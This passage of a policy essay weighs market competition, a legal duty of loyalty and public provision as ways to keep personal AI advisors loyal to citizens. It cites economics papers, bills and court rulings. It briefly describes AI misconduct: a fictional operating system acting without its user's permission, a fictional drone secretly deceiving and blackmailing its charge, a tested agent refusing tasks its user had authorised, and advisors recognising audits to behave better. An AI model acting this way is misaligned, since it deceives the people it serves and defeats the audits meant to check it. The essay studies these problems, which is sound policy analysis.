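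In Malka Older's *Infomocracy* (2016), the advisor is a global public body called Information. Most of the world is divided into districts of about 100,000 people, and each elects its own choice of government. Information supplies voters with facts, checks what the parties say and helps to run the election. Everyone can use it, so a poor voter needn't hire an editor. Older was thinking about corporate control at the time. In an essay from the same year, which Coté quotes, she lists "search algorithms that privilege certain results and render others invisible" among the ways companies exploit technology.

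A public body can hide results too, and Older shows that Information can do harm. It watches people closely and employs powerful agents, and one of her main characters campaigns against the whole electoral system. Saboteurs also knock Information out during the vote, which shows how much a society risks by relying on one supplier. Information also explains the world to voters in general and doesn't take any one voter's side. If it had misdescribed the data-centre tax, Ruth would have needed someone else to help her complain.

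### Companions that leave and Minds that nobody owns

In the film *Her* (2013), Theodore, a lonely man who writes letters for other people, buys an operating system from a company called Element Software. It names itself Samantha, sorts his email and becomes his girlfriend. Samantha also sends a collection of his letters to a publisher without asking him. Theodore is delighted because the publisher likes them, but an agent that acts without permission could as easily have sent them to someone he wanted to avoid.

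After the sale, the company mostly disappears from the story. Nobody discusses what Samantha costs to run, who can read her conversations with Theodore, or whether the company could make her recommend its other products. The operating systems write their own upgrade. Samantha admits that she is talking to thousands of other people and is in love with hundreds of them, and soon afterwards all the systems leave together. Theodore loses Samantha, who was both his secretary and his partner, without any notice from the company that sold her to him. The film conveys very well how losing an advisor would feel, but its systems choose to leave, whereas a real user is more likely to lose her advisor because the provider has changed its prices, its rules or its model.

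In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, no company provides the AI advisors. The Culture is a civilisation without money, where vast artificial intelligences called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds that people live on. Anyone can ask a Mind for help, and nobody can buy a better one. Nobody owns the Minds, which count as citizens and maintain their own hardware. This removes the problems of payment and upkeep, and most of the inequality.

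An advisor that nobody owns can still be disloyal. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone blackmails Gurgeh, a brilliant game player, who then agrees to travel to a brutal empire and compete in the game that decides who rules it. Another drone goes with him as his guide. At the end, the reader learns that the two drones were the same one, and that it had been working all along for the branch of Gurgeh's own society, the Culture, that wanted the empire to fall. Many readers will approve of that cause. But although the guide was free and no company had paid it to mislead Gurgeh, it was still working for someone else, and he had no way to find out.

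The Culture novels mostly take place thousands of years after people came to depend on the Minds, so they seldom have to explain how anyone agreed to it. The historian Jill Lepore thinks that stories about powerful machines often have this gap. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she asks how the robots got so much power and who gave it to them. When a company or government offers citizens an advisor, the citizens can still ask what it is for, who will pay for it and how they could stop using it.

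## The case for leaving provision to competing companies

Supporters of competition think a citizen's best protection is being able to stop using an advisor. If Ruth suspects that hers is slanting its answers about the data-centre tax, she can cancel her subscription and try another company's advisor that evening, without having to prove it in court or persuade a regulator. Her provider knows this, so it has a reason to treat her well before she complains.

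### Why rivals might produce loyal advisors

Krier makes this case most fully. He writes that a user who dislikes a provider's rules "is not a captive" and will switch to another. He expects the pressure to keep users to turn agents into "powerful and loyal advocates for their users".

He expects real competition for several reasons. More companies are developing general-purpose models, costs are falling, and firms that can't afford to train a model can adapt someone else's. Network effects are also weaker than in social media. A person who leaves a social network loses touch with the friends who stay, but an advisor that reads council papers is just as useful if none of her friends has one. He also says switching costs, the money and trouble of changing supplier, are "approaching zero", so users would soon spot and abandon a parasitic agent, though he gives no figures for this.

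The argument from innovation is partly about local knowledge. In *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, an episode of Benzell and Fradkin's economics podcast, Krier said that much useful knowledge is never written down. He therefore doubts that one giant model could guess what everyone needs, and expects firms closer to the customer to do some of the tailoring. A small company could rent a strong model and build an advisor that understands how Ruth's county sets its budget. Fradkin suggested that small cities or school boards might let agents represent residents at meetings, which would show other places what they were missing. Krier liked the idea but pointed out that Estonia's efficient digital government hadn't given its neighbours much incentive to copy it straight away. He expects companies to move faster than governments.

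Krier also distrusts central suppliers. He argues that planners can't know why a particular household wants what it wants, and that special interests end up capturing the rules planners write. His vouchers, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, would let citizens choose their advisors. Central supply is more worrying for political advice than for parking disputes, because a government that supplied the advisors would be supplying advice on whether to re-elect it.

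Meta makes its own version of the market argument in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), a short statement signed by Mark Zuckerberg. He promises everyone a superintelligence that helps them reach their own goals. He contrasts this with unnamed others in the industry who, he says, want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living on a "dole". He doesn't discuss what would happen if Meta and a user wanted different things.

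He took up that question a year later in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (2026), where he writes that an agent should share the goals of the person using it, "not our company's". His reason is commercial. People won't trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it acts against their interests, so they won't adopt it. He also argues that no single system could suit people who disagree about what matters. His example is a model that refused to help with a letter to prospective parents at a school because it considered standardised testing unethical. The letter-writer could go to another provider if there were several, but if there were only one, its view of testing would affect everyone.

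Zuckerberg says that if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal agents, the companies will have solved the problem of aligning the agents with individuals' interests. This goes too far, because people often use products that they don't trust or whose faults they can't see. His letter also never mentions advertising, as PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* points out, although advertising brings Meta more than $59 billion a quarter.

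### When the providers' biases cancel out

Krier and Zuckerberg argue informally, but a mathematical result also supports their case. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a user can do nearly as well with several disloyal AI systems as with one loyal one, provided that they are disloyal in different ways. In the paper's example, a doctor consults models that drug companies have built or sponsored. Each model's advice aims at patients' recovery but also favours its sponsor's drugs. Across all the companies' models, the biases toward particular drugs cancel out, leaving the shared aim of helping patients recover.

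More precisely, let *u*(*a*, *y*) measure how good action *a* is for the user when the state of the world is *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) measure how good it is for provider *i*. The proof assumes that some weighted sum of the providers' interests, with no negative weights, comes within a small error ε of the user's interests:

|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε for every *a* and *y*,

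where *c* is a constant. Nobody has to calculate the weights, which only need to exist.

In the version most like a consumer market, each provider commits to how its model will behave, and the user tries them all and picks the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove that in equilibrium, when no provider could gain by changing its model while the others keep theirs, the user is at most 2ε worse off than she would be with a perfectly loyal model.

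Suppose she were worse off than that. Any provider could then win her over by offering the perfectly loyal model. In equilibrium no provider wants to do this, so each must like the present outcome at least as much as the one the loyal model would bring. But her interests are roughly a weighted sum of theirs, so she must like the present outcome almost as much as the loyal model's, which contradicts the assumption.

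The researchers also simulated small markets with up to six providers. Going from one provider to two usually helped the user significantly. The researchers tested the assumption by comparing nine language models' answers with those of people in American opinion surveys. The best weighted mix of models matched individual respondents better than any single model did. That supports the assumption, although the mix may still not match people closely.

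The result protects Ruth less when she asks about the tax. If every company that offers advisors depends on data centres, they will all be biased in the same direction, and no set of weights will remove the bias. The error ε is then about as large as the shared bias, so a guarantee of 2ε gives her little protection. Competition might stop her advisor from favouring one company's products but still leave it favouring low taxes on the industry. She would need at least one provider with a different interest, such as a teachers' union.

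A second paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), extends the analysis to many users who want different things. If providers can tailor their models to each person, a similar condition guarantees everyone a nearly optimal result. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, the market can settle into a state where the models give people almost no useful information. A provider may withhold information because it dislikes what some users would do with it, and then all the other users lose it too. These results give some formal support to the argument from diversity.

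Both papers assume users can work out which advisor serves them best. The first calls its analysis highly stylised, partly because it assumes users draw the correct conclusions from what the models tell them.

### What users need to be able to do

In practice, competition can protect Ruth only under four conditions, none of which is certain to hold. She must be able to judge the advice, take her advisor's memory with her when she leaves, use her chosen advisor with outside services, and choose among several providers that really differ.

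It isn't clear how many real alternatives there will be. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the economics of AI agents, leaves open whether successful providers will need to train their own models. If they do, the high cost of training will probably leave few providers. If they don't, there may be dozens of brands, but many could be renting the same model.

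Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent for using outside services. A "bring-your-own" agent comes with the user and works across many sites, though the user needn't have built it. A "bowling-shoe" agent, named after the shoes that bowling alleys lend to customers, is provided by the site. Kapoor and colleagues call this a platform agent. It is easy to use and reliable, and it has access to the site's own data, but the user can't take it elsewhere. A benefits office's agent might know the exact status of a claim, but a claimant appealing against the office's decision would probably want her own agent.

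Agents from outside a platform save it computing costs and some legal liability, but they also deprive it of information about users and chances to steer them. Some platforms already use lawsuits, technical rules and terms of service to keep such agents out. Shahidi and colleagues warn that a user who brings her own agent may get slower or poorer access.

In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a published comment on that paper, the economist David Rothschild is more confident that consumers will end up with agents they control. He expects these agents to deal directly with businesses' own agents. He thinks current agents, which click through websites as a person would, can't last because businesses are resisting them. But he warns that large platforms could keep switching costs high by restricting which agents can communicate with theirs.

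This is a problem for Krier because his imagined society depends on millions of agents bargaining with each other. If agents bargained more easily with others from the same provider, each would become more useful as more people joined that provider, and the network effects he considers weak would grow stronger. He sounds less sure in the podcast interview than in his essay. He expects some platforms to insist on their own agents, and says it isn't clear that users will own theirs.

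The advisor's memory may be an even bigger obstacle to leaving. Ruth could copy her old conversations to a new provider fairly easily. The conclusions her advisor has drawn from them are harder to move, because the provider may not show them to her and another model may not be able to use them. She would also have to reconnect her bank, email and other accounts. Krier's argument works only if the control he wants users to have over their profiles includes being able to move them to a competitor in a form it can use.

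A provider could be loyal while its users were still choosing and less loyal once they had settled in. Collina and colleagues rule this out in their proof by assuming that providers commit to a fixed model, but they acknowledge that this assumption will fit less well as agents remember more and change over time.

The history of online shopping gives reason for caution about falling switching costs. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers by making prices easy to compare. The differences persisted, partly because products varied and partly because sellers found ways to make comparison confusing.

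### Why advice is hard to judge

Even if Ruth could leave at no cost, she would need to know when to leave. Economists use the term credence goods for things whose quality buyers have to take on trust, often even after using them. If a garage replaces a part and the car runs well, the owner still doesn't know whether the old part needed replacing. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) cites Cathy Wessells's explanation that these markets work badly because sellers know more than buyers, who usually can't test the product before buying it.

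Political advice is harder to judge than a car repair. Suppose Ruth follows her advisor's recommendation and votes against the tax, the tax fails, and two years later her electricity bill has risen. The bill might have risen further if the tax had passed, or the revenue might have paid for grid improvements that kept it down. Ruth can't observe which would have happened, and if she asks her advisor what went wrong, she is relying on the same source whose advice she is trying to judge.

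Krier expects people to start by using agents for office thermostats and household chores, and to trust them with larger matters once the agents have done these jobs well. Trust will probably grow this way, but success with chores is mostly evidence of competence. A provider that meant to slant its advice on a tax would still have every reason to handle chores well, because doing so would earn users' trust.

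Supporters of the market reply, first, that advisors should be held to a realistic standard. Rothschild complains that researchers often compare agents with an all-knowing ideal instead of with the people the agents would assist or replace. Without an advisor, Ruth would rely on campaign leaflets and her brother, who works for the industry. A slightly biased advisor might still leave her better informed.

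Reviews would help with faults that users can see, such as missed deadlines and badly completed forms. They would help less with slanted advice, since an advisor that told people what they wanted to hear might get excellent reviews.

Independent testing is more promising. Wessells says that consumers generally trust an independent third party more than the producer. A testing organisation could invent fifty households, have each of them ask every advisor about the data-centre tax, and publish the differences. Providers might learn to recognise the tests and behave better during them. Personalisation would also limit the tests, because testers would see what an advisor tells invented people but not what it tells Ruth. The tailoring that helps users in the second paper by Collina and colleagues therefore also makes advisors harder to inspect from outside. Volunteers could partly solve this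 problem by giving testers their real conversations.

Rival advisors could also check each other. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to use agents to interview and test other agents. This is probably the best reply in the market's favor, because Ruth wouldn't have to understand the fiscal analysis. She could ask a competing company's advisor what her own advisor's answer had left out, and that company would have a good reason to make the check thorough. The competing advisor might also exaggerate, and it would probably miss any bias the two companies shared. Ruth should also be wary of asking her current advisor to assess possible replacements, since its provider would lose a customer if it recommended one.

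The remaining reply is to make leaving easier by law. Shahidi and colleagues list common technical standards as one way to limit the power of dominant firms, though they warn that those firms may try to shape the rules in their favor. One rule could require providers to hand over an advisor's memory in a usable form, and another could require banks and public offices to accept any advisor that met basic security standards. Krier could consistently support both, because he already relies on the state to enforce the contracts that agents make, and Ruth would still choose her own advisor.

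## The case for a legal duty of loyalty

Rules that make it easier to leave would help Ruth only once she suspected that her advisor had misled her. Most people who hire lawyers have the same problem, because they can't tell whether a contract protects them as well as it should. Courts and legislators hold every lawyer to a fiduciary duty rather than expecting clients to keep changing lawyers until they find an honest one. Supporters of a duty of loyalty want the same rule for companies that supply AI advisors.

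### What lawyers and financial advisers owe

Fiduciary duties suit relationships in which one side has more knowledge and power and the other can't write a contract that covers everything. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes two broad duties, loyalty and care. Care means working with proper skill and diligence. Each profession also has narrower rules. A lawyer must avoid conflicts of interest, guard the client's secrets and keep the client informed. An investment adviser must carry out instructions on the best available terms, keep records and invest as a prudent investor would.

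In the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, loyalty forbids an agent to profit from deals made for the principal, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's secrets for anyone else's benefit (Kolt, 2025, *Governing AI Agents*). If Ruth's provider helped her dispute her electricity bill and sold the details of her complaint to the electricity company, it would break at least the last of these rules. The agent also may not exploit gaps in the instructions, so the principal doesn't have to foresee every trick.

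Kolt also wants AI agents to tell users about facts that might create a conflict of interest. But *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) argues that disclosure is not enough, because a user needs time and skill to make sense of it and may never see the options the agent rejected. A note under Ruth's answer saying that her provider depends on data centres would be honest, but she still wouldn't know how to correct for it.

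### From social media to AI agents

The law professor Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that companies such as Facebook and Google should be "information fiduciaries". Like doctors and lawyers, these companies collect intimate facts about people who can't see how those facts are used, so Balkin thought they should owe similar duties. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, also law professors, developed this into a general duty of loyalty for companies that hold personal data. Loyalty could mean following the user's directions, or it could mean serving her best interests, which gives the company more discretion. Benthall and Shekman explain that Richards and Hartzog prefer the second reading because users rarely understand these systems well enough to give good instructions. For example, an email provider acting in users' best interests might keep deleted messages for a while in case someone deleted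 them by accident.

Benthall and Shekman turn the idea into six steps for designing or auditing an AI system. The designer identifies the setting the system operates in, its principals, their interests, and how to combine those interests when they conflict. She then checks that the system is loyal to those interests and careful enough for the setting. The second step, identifying the principals, rules out much current practice, since companies mostly design AI to benefit whoever deploys it. The user's consent isn't enough to justify this practice, because a fiduciary has to make sure that consenting was in the user's interest.

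Kolt asks whether the usual ways of controlling human agents would work on software. An employer can offer a bonus or threaten dismissal, but money and reputation don't necessarily influence an AI agent. Programming it to seek money for itself would create the conflict of interest that the law is meant to prevent. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore put the duty on the companies that train and deploy the agent, which have assets to pay damages. Because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent directly, they doubt that courts would impose this duty on their own, and they want legislation.

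A company could also accept the duty voluntarily, an approach being developed by the Loyal Agents project, which is run by Stanford and the consumer group Consumer Reports. The project's first major test report (Greenwood 2026, in *Loyal Agent Evals*) includes a survey of the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None of the four companies accepted fiduciary duties in these terms, and paying for a better plan generally didn't change this. Greenwood points out that firms selling software to lawyers often accept limited duties, because lawyers couldn't otherwise use their products for confidential work. He suggests that a business building an agent on someone else's model could make similar promises to its customers. Such a business could promise not to take commissions, but it would find it harder to promise that the developer hadn't trained a slant into the model.

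### Bills that would impose the duty

In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls one of the first serious federal efforts to regulate consumer agents. The bill, now before the Senate's commerce committee, would let people bring their own agents to large online platforms and would give those agents legal duties toward the people they serve. The June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), would bar an agent from managing a user's affairs in ways that benefit the agent at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would also bar the agent from using the user's data for advertising. No contract or consent form could waive these duties.

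The duties cover tasks such as managing purchases, posts and account settings. Goodman (2026) notes in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that the focus on commerce avoids the hardest free-speech objections but leaves platforms free to favour their own interests outside it. Ruth's advisor would have to be loyal when it bought her a kettle, but probably not when it explained the data-centre tax. The duty proposed by Genasci Smith and colleagues has a similar gap, since it applies only when an agent acts with delegated authority and would start in fields such as health care and finance.

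A North Carolina bill comes closer to covering political advice. The North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), which went to a Senate committee in May, would forbid companies to design chatbots that influence users against their best interests. However, it exempts government bodies that provide chatbots for official purposes. If Ruth lived in North Carolina and the county ran her advisor, the county would owe her no duty of loyalty under the bill, even though the county wanted the tax revenue. *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, had already criticised a North Carolina duty of loyalty as too sweeping and preferred measures such as clear disclosures.

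Most of the chatbot laws that states have passed are narrower. Oregon and Washington enacted laws on companion chatbots in March 2026, as Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports, and many of the other bills in Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* protect minors. The European Union has gone further in one respect, because its Data Governance Act requires companies that help people manage their data rights to act in those people's best interests, though managing data rights is a much smaller job than advising someone on how to vote.

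Some consumer advocates would rather treat chatbots as products. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) proposes a model law that would make a company liable for injuries its chatbot caused even if it had taken all reasonable care, as with a charger that starts a fire. When someone suffers an obvious injury, this rule is stricter on the company than a fiduciary duty. But it would probably do little for Ruth, because a person who has read a slanted account of a tax cannot show an injury.

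### Loyalty to users and duties to shareholders

The best-known critics of Balkin's idea are Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, and the law professor David Pozen. Their 2019 paper, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, points out that company directors already owe a fiduciary duty to shareholders. A doctor may be tempted to order an unnecessary test but can run an honest practice without doing so, whereas a company that earns its money by watching users and selling access to their attention has a conflict with them in its ordinary business. Khan and Pozen conclude that the proposal could fix only a small part of the problem, and only by weakening directors' duties to shareholders, the basic principles of fiduciary law, or both (quoted in LPE Project, *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*).

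Balkin replied that directors' duties to shareholders have always applied only within the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors would have to obey it as they obey pollution limits, and shareholders couldn't complain about the lost profit. Benthall and Shekman agree and add that breaking such a law would also hurt shareholders, through fines and lost customers. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that companies in health care and finance already balance duties to patients or clients with duties to shareholders.

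I think this answers the narrow legal objection.

It is less convincing as a prediction of how companies would behave. Fines protect users only if breaches are discovered, and a director who expected slanted advice to go unnoticed could still decide it was profitable. The strength of Khan and Pozen's objection therefore depends on how well anyone can enforce the duty and on how the provider earns its money.

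They also worry that a fiduciary law would make people complacent about the companies' size and power. They had some reason to, since Mark Zuckerberg appeared to endorse Balkin's idea shortly before their paper came out, according to Open Markets Institute's *"Information Fiduciaries" Idea Won't Fix Platform Monopolies*. A duty of loyalty doesn't prevent legislators from breaking up companies or making it easier for users to switch, but a company might accept the duty in the hope of avoiding those measures.

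### Deciding what the user's interest is

A court would have to know what Ruth's interests were before it could find that an advisor had betrayed them. The North Carolina bill defines best interests as those "affected by the entrustment of data, labor, or attention", but gives no way to identify them. Warner's draft refers instead to the user's directions and reasonable expectations. This standard is closer to serving people's interests as they see them, and gives a company less room to overrule users for their own good.

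Benthall and Shekman suggest that a system could learn people's interests from their behaviour, their stated preferences or measures of their well-being. They use a standard equation for decisions that have effects over time:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of { *r*(*s*, *a*) + *β* E[*V*(*s*′) | *s*, *a*] }

Here *V*(*s*) is the value of being in situation *s*, *r* is the immediate benefit of action *a*, and the last term is the expected value of the situation *s*′ that follows. *β*, between 0 and 1, sets how much future benefits count. Suppose the tax would leave Ruth's household $100 worse off this year and $60 better off in each of the next two. With *β* at 0.9, the later gains are worth about $103, so she should vote for the tax. With *β* at 0.8, they are worth about $86, so she should vote against it. Neither value would look unreasonable, so a provider that wanted the tax to fail could choose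 0.8.

Ruth's past behaviour wouldn't settle the question, because many different sets of interests can explain it. The law has a prudent investor standard for investments but no equivalent for voting, and few people would want a government to write one. A loyal advisor would have to tell Ruth that the answer depends on how much she cares about later years, and ask her.

### Proving a breach

The next requirement is evidence. Warner's draft would make agents keep real-time records of their actions and show those records to users who ask. The records could show that an agent had booked a more expensive hotel owned by its provider's partner, but they would be much less useful for showing why. Goodman writes that reliable records of an agent's reasoning don't yet exist, and that a plausible mistake about what a user wanted may be hard to distinguish from self-dealing. If Ruth's advisor left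 out her son's school, the provider could say that the advisor had misjudged what mattered to her.

When evidence is this scarce, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Kolt adapts a proposal from Richards and Hartzog to presume that an agent is disloyal until its actions are shown to serve the user. Warner's draft would instead have the FTC presume that an agent complies if an independent body has certified it, unless someone shows otherwise. Certification would encourage companies to submit to inspection, but Ruth would then need evidence to overcome the presumption, and most of that evidence is on the provider's computers.

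This difficulty is why Hall, in *Building Political Superintelligence*, wants the duty backed by technical architecture that makes violations detectable. Parts of that architecture exist. Greenwood's report describes 47 test scenarios, 40 for consumers and 7 for businesses. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, a written contract setting out its duties and a file of what the user had authorised. Simple programs checked specific points, such as whether the agent had offered a chance to confirm a purchase, and another language model judged the whole response. The agent passed 33 of the consumer scenarios and all 7 business ones. It failed some scenarios because it was too cautious and refused tasks that the user had authorised.

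The agent also passed every test of whether a seller's payment had swayed its recommendation, but these tests covered only three scenarios. More importantly, the agent had been told to be loyal. The results suggest that a willing provider can get loyal behaviour from a model, but they don't show that a tester could catch a provider unwilling to do this.

An auditor who could see the provider's hidden instructions might do better, because she could ask Ruth's question with and without them and compare the answers. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) identifies secret instructions as a possible breach of loyalty when they conflict with the user's own. The comparison would expose an order to use only the county's summary of the tax. It wouldn't expose a slant from training, because the auditor would have no unslanted copy of the model to compare. Kolt considers using other AI systems as monitors.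 They could keep up with an agent's speed, but they could also share its faults.

Checking who an agent represents is easier than checking whether its advice is honest. Warner's draft tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology to find or write standards for verifying an agent's identity, the limits of its authority and its record of actions. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the draft doesn't require companies to adopt the standards. Even if every company adopted them, Ruth couldn't use them to confirm that her agent's advice was honest, though a bank could confirm that the agent represented her.

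### Who could sue, and for what

A citizen who did find evidence would still need someone willing to bring a case. Genasci Smith and colleagues think private lawsuits alone would fail, because most victims would never know they had been harmed and each would usually have lost little. Warner's draft relies on the FTC, which could act on users' complaints, remove a provider from its register and seek fines. Each affected user would count as a separate violation, so a small slant that reached a million people could lead to very large fines.

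But the FTC is less independent than it used to be. Goodman notes that the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). This loss of independence matters more for political advice than for shopping advice, since a president might not want the agency to pursue a provider whose slant helped his party. Winters and colleagues would let users and state attorneys general sue under their model law, which would make it harder for one official to block every case.

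Fiduciary law has an advantage in remedies. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that a lawyer who trades shares on a client's secrets breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. If the same rule applied to advisors, Ruth would only have to prove the disloyalty, not that the slanted answer changed her vote or that her bill would have been lower if the tax had passed. A court could then make the provider give up its gains, although it couldn't give her the vote back. The law on ordinary errors is less settled. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner's bill doesn't say whether the user, the seller, the platform or the provider should bear the loss when an agent exceeds its authority.

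### Whether chats stay confidential

People tell lawyers things they would hide from almost anyone else, partly because a court usually can't force the lawyer to repeat them. They will tell similar secrets to an AI advisor that handles their benefits claims and tax disputes. A duty of confidentiality would stop the provider from selling or volunteering those secrets, but wouldn't by itself let the provider defy a court. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit, although the users were not parties to the case.

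In American courts, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice, and the work-product rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Greenwood summarises three federal rulings from 2026 that applied these rules to AI. In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal defendant had used the public version of Claude to prepare material for his defence without his lawyer asking him to. The court held that neither rule protected the material, but left open whether the result might differ if a lawyer had directed the work.

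The other two rulings gave users more protection. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the court held that the work-product rule still protected material that someone without a lawyer had prepared with AI for her own case. The court in *Morgan v. V2X* also preserved that protection, and added safeguards for using confidential material with AI. But all three cases concerned preparation for court. If Ruth mentioned undeclared income while asking about a benefits claim, with no lawyer and no lawsuit, these rulings would give her little reason to expect protection.

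Legislators could give users more protection. The North Carolina bill would make companies consider users' best interests before letting the government or anyone else see their data. Winters and colleagues would go further by requiring a wiretap warrant before a government body could compel a provider to hand over chats. They would also bar companies from suggesting that chats are confidential, which is sensible while the law protects them so little. But a fiduciary advisor would need a law that let it truthfully promise confidentiality, because people who expect the benefits office to read their questions will leave out the facts the advisor most needs.

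## The case for public provision

A duty of loyalty governs how a company treats its users, but it doesn't oblige the company to serve anyone. Lawyers owe duties to their clients, but those duties don't help a defendant who can't afford a lawyer, so many countries pay for one. Supporters of public provision argue that if citizens come to need an AI advisor to follow politics or deal with officials, the state should similarly make sure that everyone has one.

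### Running, paying or regulating

People who call for "public" AI can mean different arrangements. Public AI, a nonprofit that offers access to publicly funded models, compares its work to a public library, a public utility and the BBC. A city usually runs its own libraries, but a private company may supply its electricity under rules about price and service.

If the state ran the advisor, a public agency would choose or train the model, write its standing instructions and store what it learned about each citizen. The state could instead pay for advisors that citizens choose from private companies. It could also treat advisors as a utility, with a regulator that caps the price of a basic service, requires companies to accept every customer and forbids them to cut people off without good reason.

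| Point of control | The state runs the advisor | The state pays a supplier | The state regulates a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A public body, or a company whose model the state adapts | The company | The company |
| Standing instructions | The agency | The company, within the contract | The company, within the regulator's rules |
| Hosting | The agency or its contractor | The company | The company, to a minimum standard |
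| Memory | The agency | The company | The company, though the regulator could let users move it |
| Access to outside services | Public offices would probably cooperate; banks and shops decide for themselves | Outside services decide | The regulator could order them to cooperate |
| Payment | Taxpayers | Taxpayers, up to a limit | Users, at a capped price |
| Switching off | The agency or its ministers | The company, though the state can stop paying | The company, for reasons the regulator allows |

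A state that only pays for the advisor gains little control over the advice, because the company still trains the model and keeps the memories. If the state runs the advisor itself, it has nearly complete control, even when it has a stake in the answer, as Ruth's county does.

### Why supporters want a public advisor

Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, have argued for public AI since shortly after ChatGPT appeared. In *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026), they blame many of AI's harms on the business strategies of the companies that sell it. They want AI to be accountable to the public and supplied at cost, like water.

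The best argument for public provision is about equal citizenship. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), a book excerpt, notes that less affluent people often vote less and suggests that equal access to an AI proxy could lower the barriers they face. It also describes a future in which AI helps people get through ballots with hundreds of items. Few citizens could study that many questions unaided, so paying for an advisor would become much like paying to vote.

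Public money could also keep advertisers out, but only if there is enough of it. Public AI's chat service is currently free because several partners donate computing power, including Amazon's cloud business and national programmes in Australia, Germany and Singapore. Sanders and Schneier report that the service may try advertising or paid plans later. A nonprofit that runs short of money can end up depending on advertisers and paying customers, as a company does.

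The argument from accountability is that citizens can vote out a government whose advisor misleads them, but not a company's board. Apertus, the leading example of public AI, only partly supports this argument. Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released the language model in September 2025. The team wrote a charter of eleven articles, on principles such as personal autonomy, and reported 97% average agreement in a survey of about 140 Swiss residents. It then used another model to score how well Apertus's answers to controversial questions followed the charter, and trained Apertus towards higher scores. The scoring model came from the Chinese company Alibaba, so a private company's product helped determine what counted as following Swiss values.

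A survey that small can show that the principles aren't outrageous, but most people will agree with privacy and autonomy in the abstract. The scientists have also kept the project largely independent of Swiss political institutions and, according to Sanders and Schneier, don't want to give up their authority over it. That independence would make it harder for a minister to slant the model, but it also means that voters who dislike the charter can't vote out the people responsible for it. The team does plan a broader democratic process for revising the charter.

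Germany provides political information at public expense in a more modest way. Its Federal Agency for Civic Education has run a voting guide called Wahl-o-Mat since 2002. *Four Ways AI Is Being Used to Strengthen Democracies Worldwide* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes how it works. A team of 24 voters under 26, helped by experts, drafts 80 questions and puts them to every registered party. The agency narrows these to 38 topics and publishes them as a quiz that shows people which party they most agree with. The state organises the quiz, but the parties supply their own answers. A guide like this would show Ruth where each party stood on the tax, but not how the tax would affect her household.

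A public advisor could also set a standard for private ones. Students in Munich built Wahl.chat, an AI alternative to the official election guide, Wahl-o-Mat, and more than 150,000 people used it in its first four months. Researchers who studied such AI tools before the 2025 federal election found serious problems with bias and invented facts, and recommended holding them to scientific evaluations like those behind Wahl-o-Mat.

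A public advisor would also add to the mix of biases that protects users in Collina and colleagues' result, since the county wants the tax and companies that depend on data centres don't. This is a reason to have a public advisor alongside private ones, because replacing them would leave only its bias.

### Defenders, vouchers and computing power

Krier, who distrusts central suppliers, would mostly have the state pay. His simplest proposal is for governments or charities to provide a baseline agent to people who can't afford one, much as some states provide public defenders. He compares the expense to building roads. He thinks it would be modest, and that society would save far more through lower legal costs and fewer stalled projects. He also expects the cost to fall towards zero as the technology becomes commonplace. Whether it does depends on what a baseline agent has to do. An agent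 that explains a form will get cheaper, but one that negotiates may have to keep up with opponents who are spending more.

Vouchers would give citizens more choice. Under Sweden's school vouchers, public money follows the child to whichever school the family picks. An agent voucher would similarly let Ruth choose her provider and take the money with her if she switched. Krier would make the credits generous for democratic decisions, health care and educational planning, but would not provide them for disputes over parking or lawn ornaments.

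However, enforcing that limit would require the provider or the state to sort Ruth's questions by subject, to know whether she had spent her voucher on the tax or on her neighbour's gnomes. She might then hesitate to ask about undeclared income. The state would also need a list of providers that could accept vouchers. It could admit only companies that accepted a duty of loyalty, but it could also misuse the list by dropping a company whose agents won too many appeals against the government.

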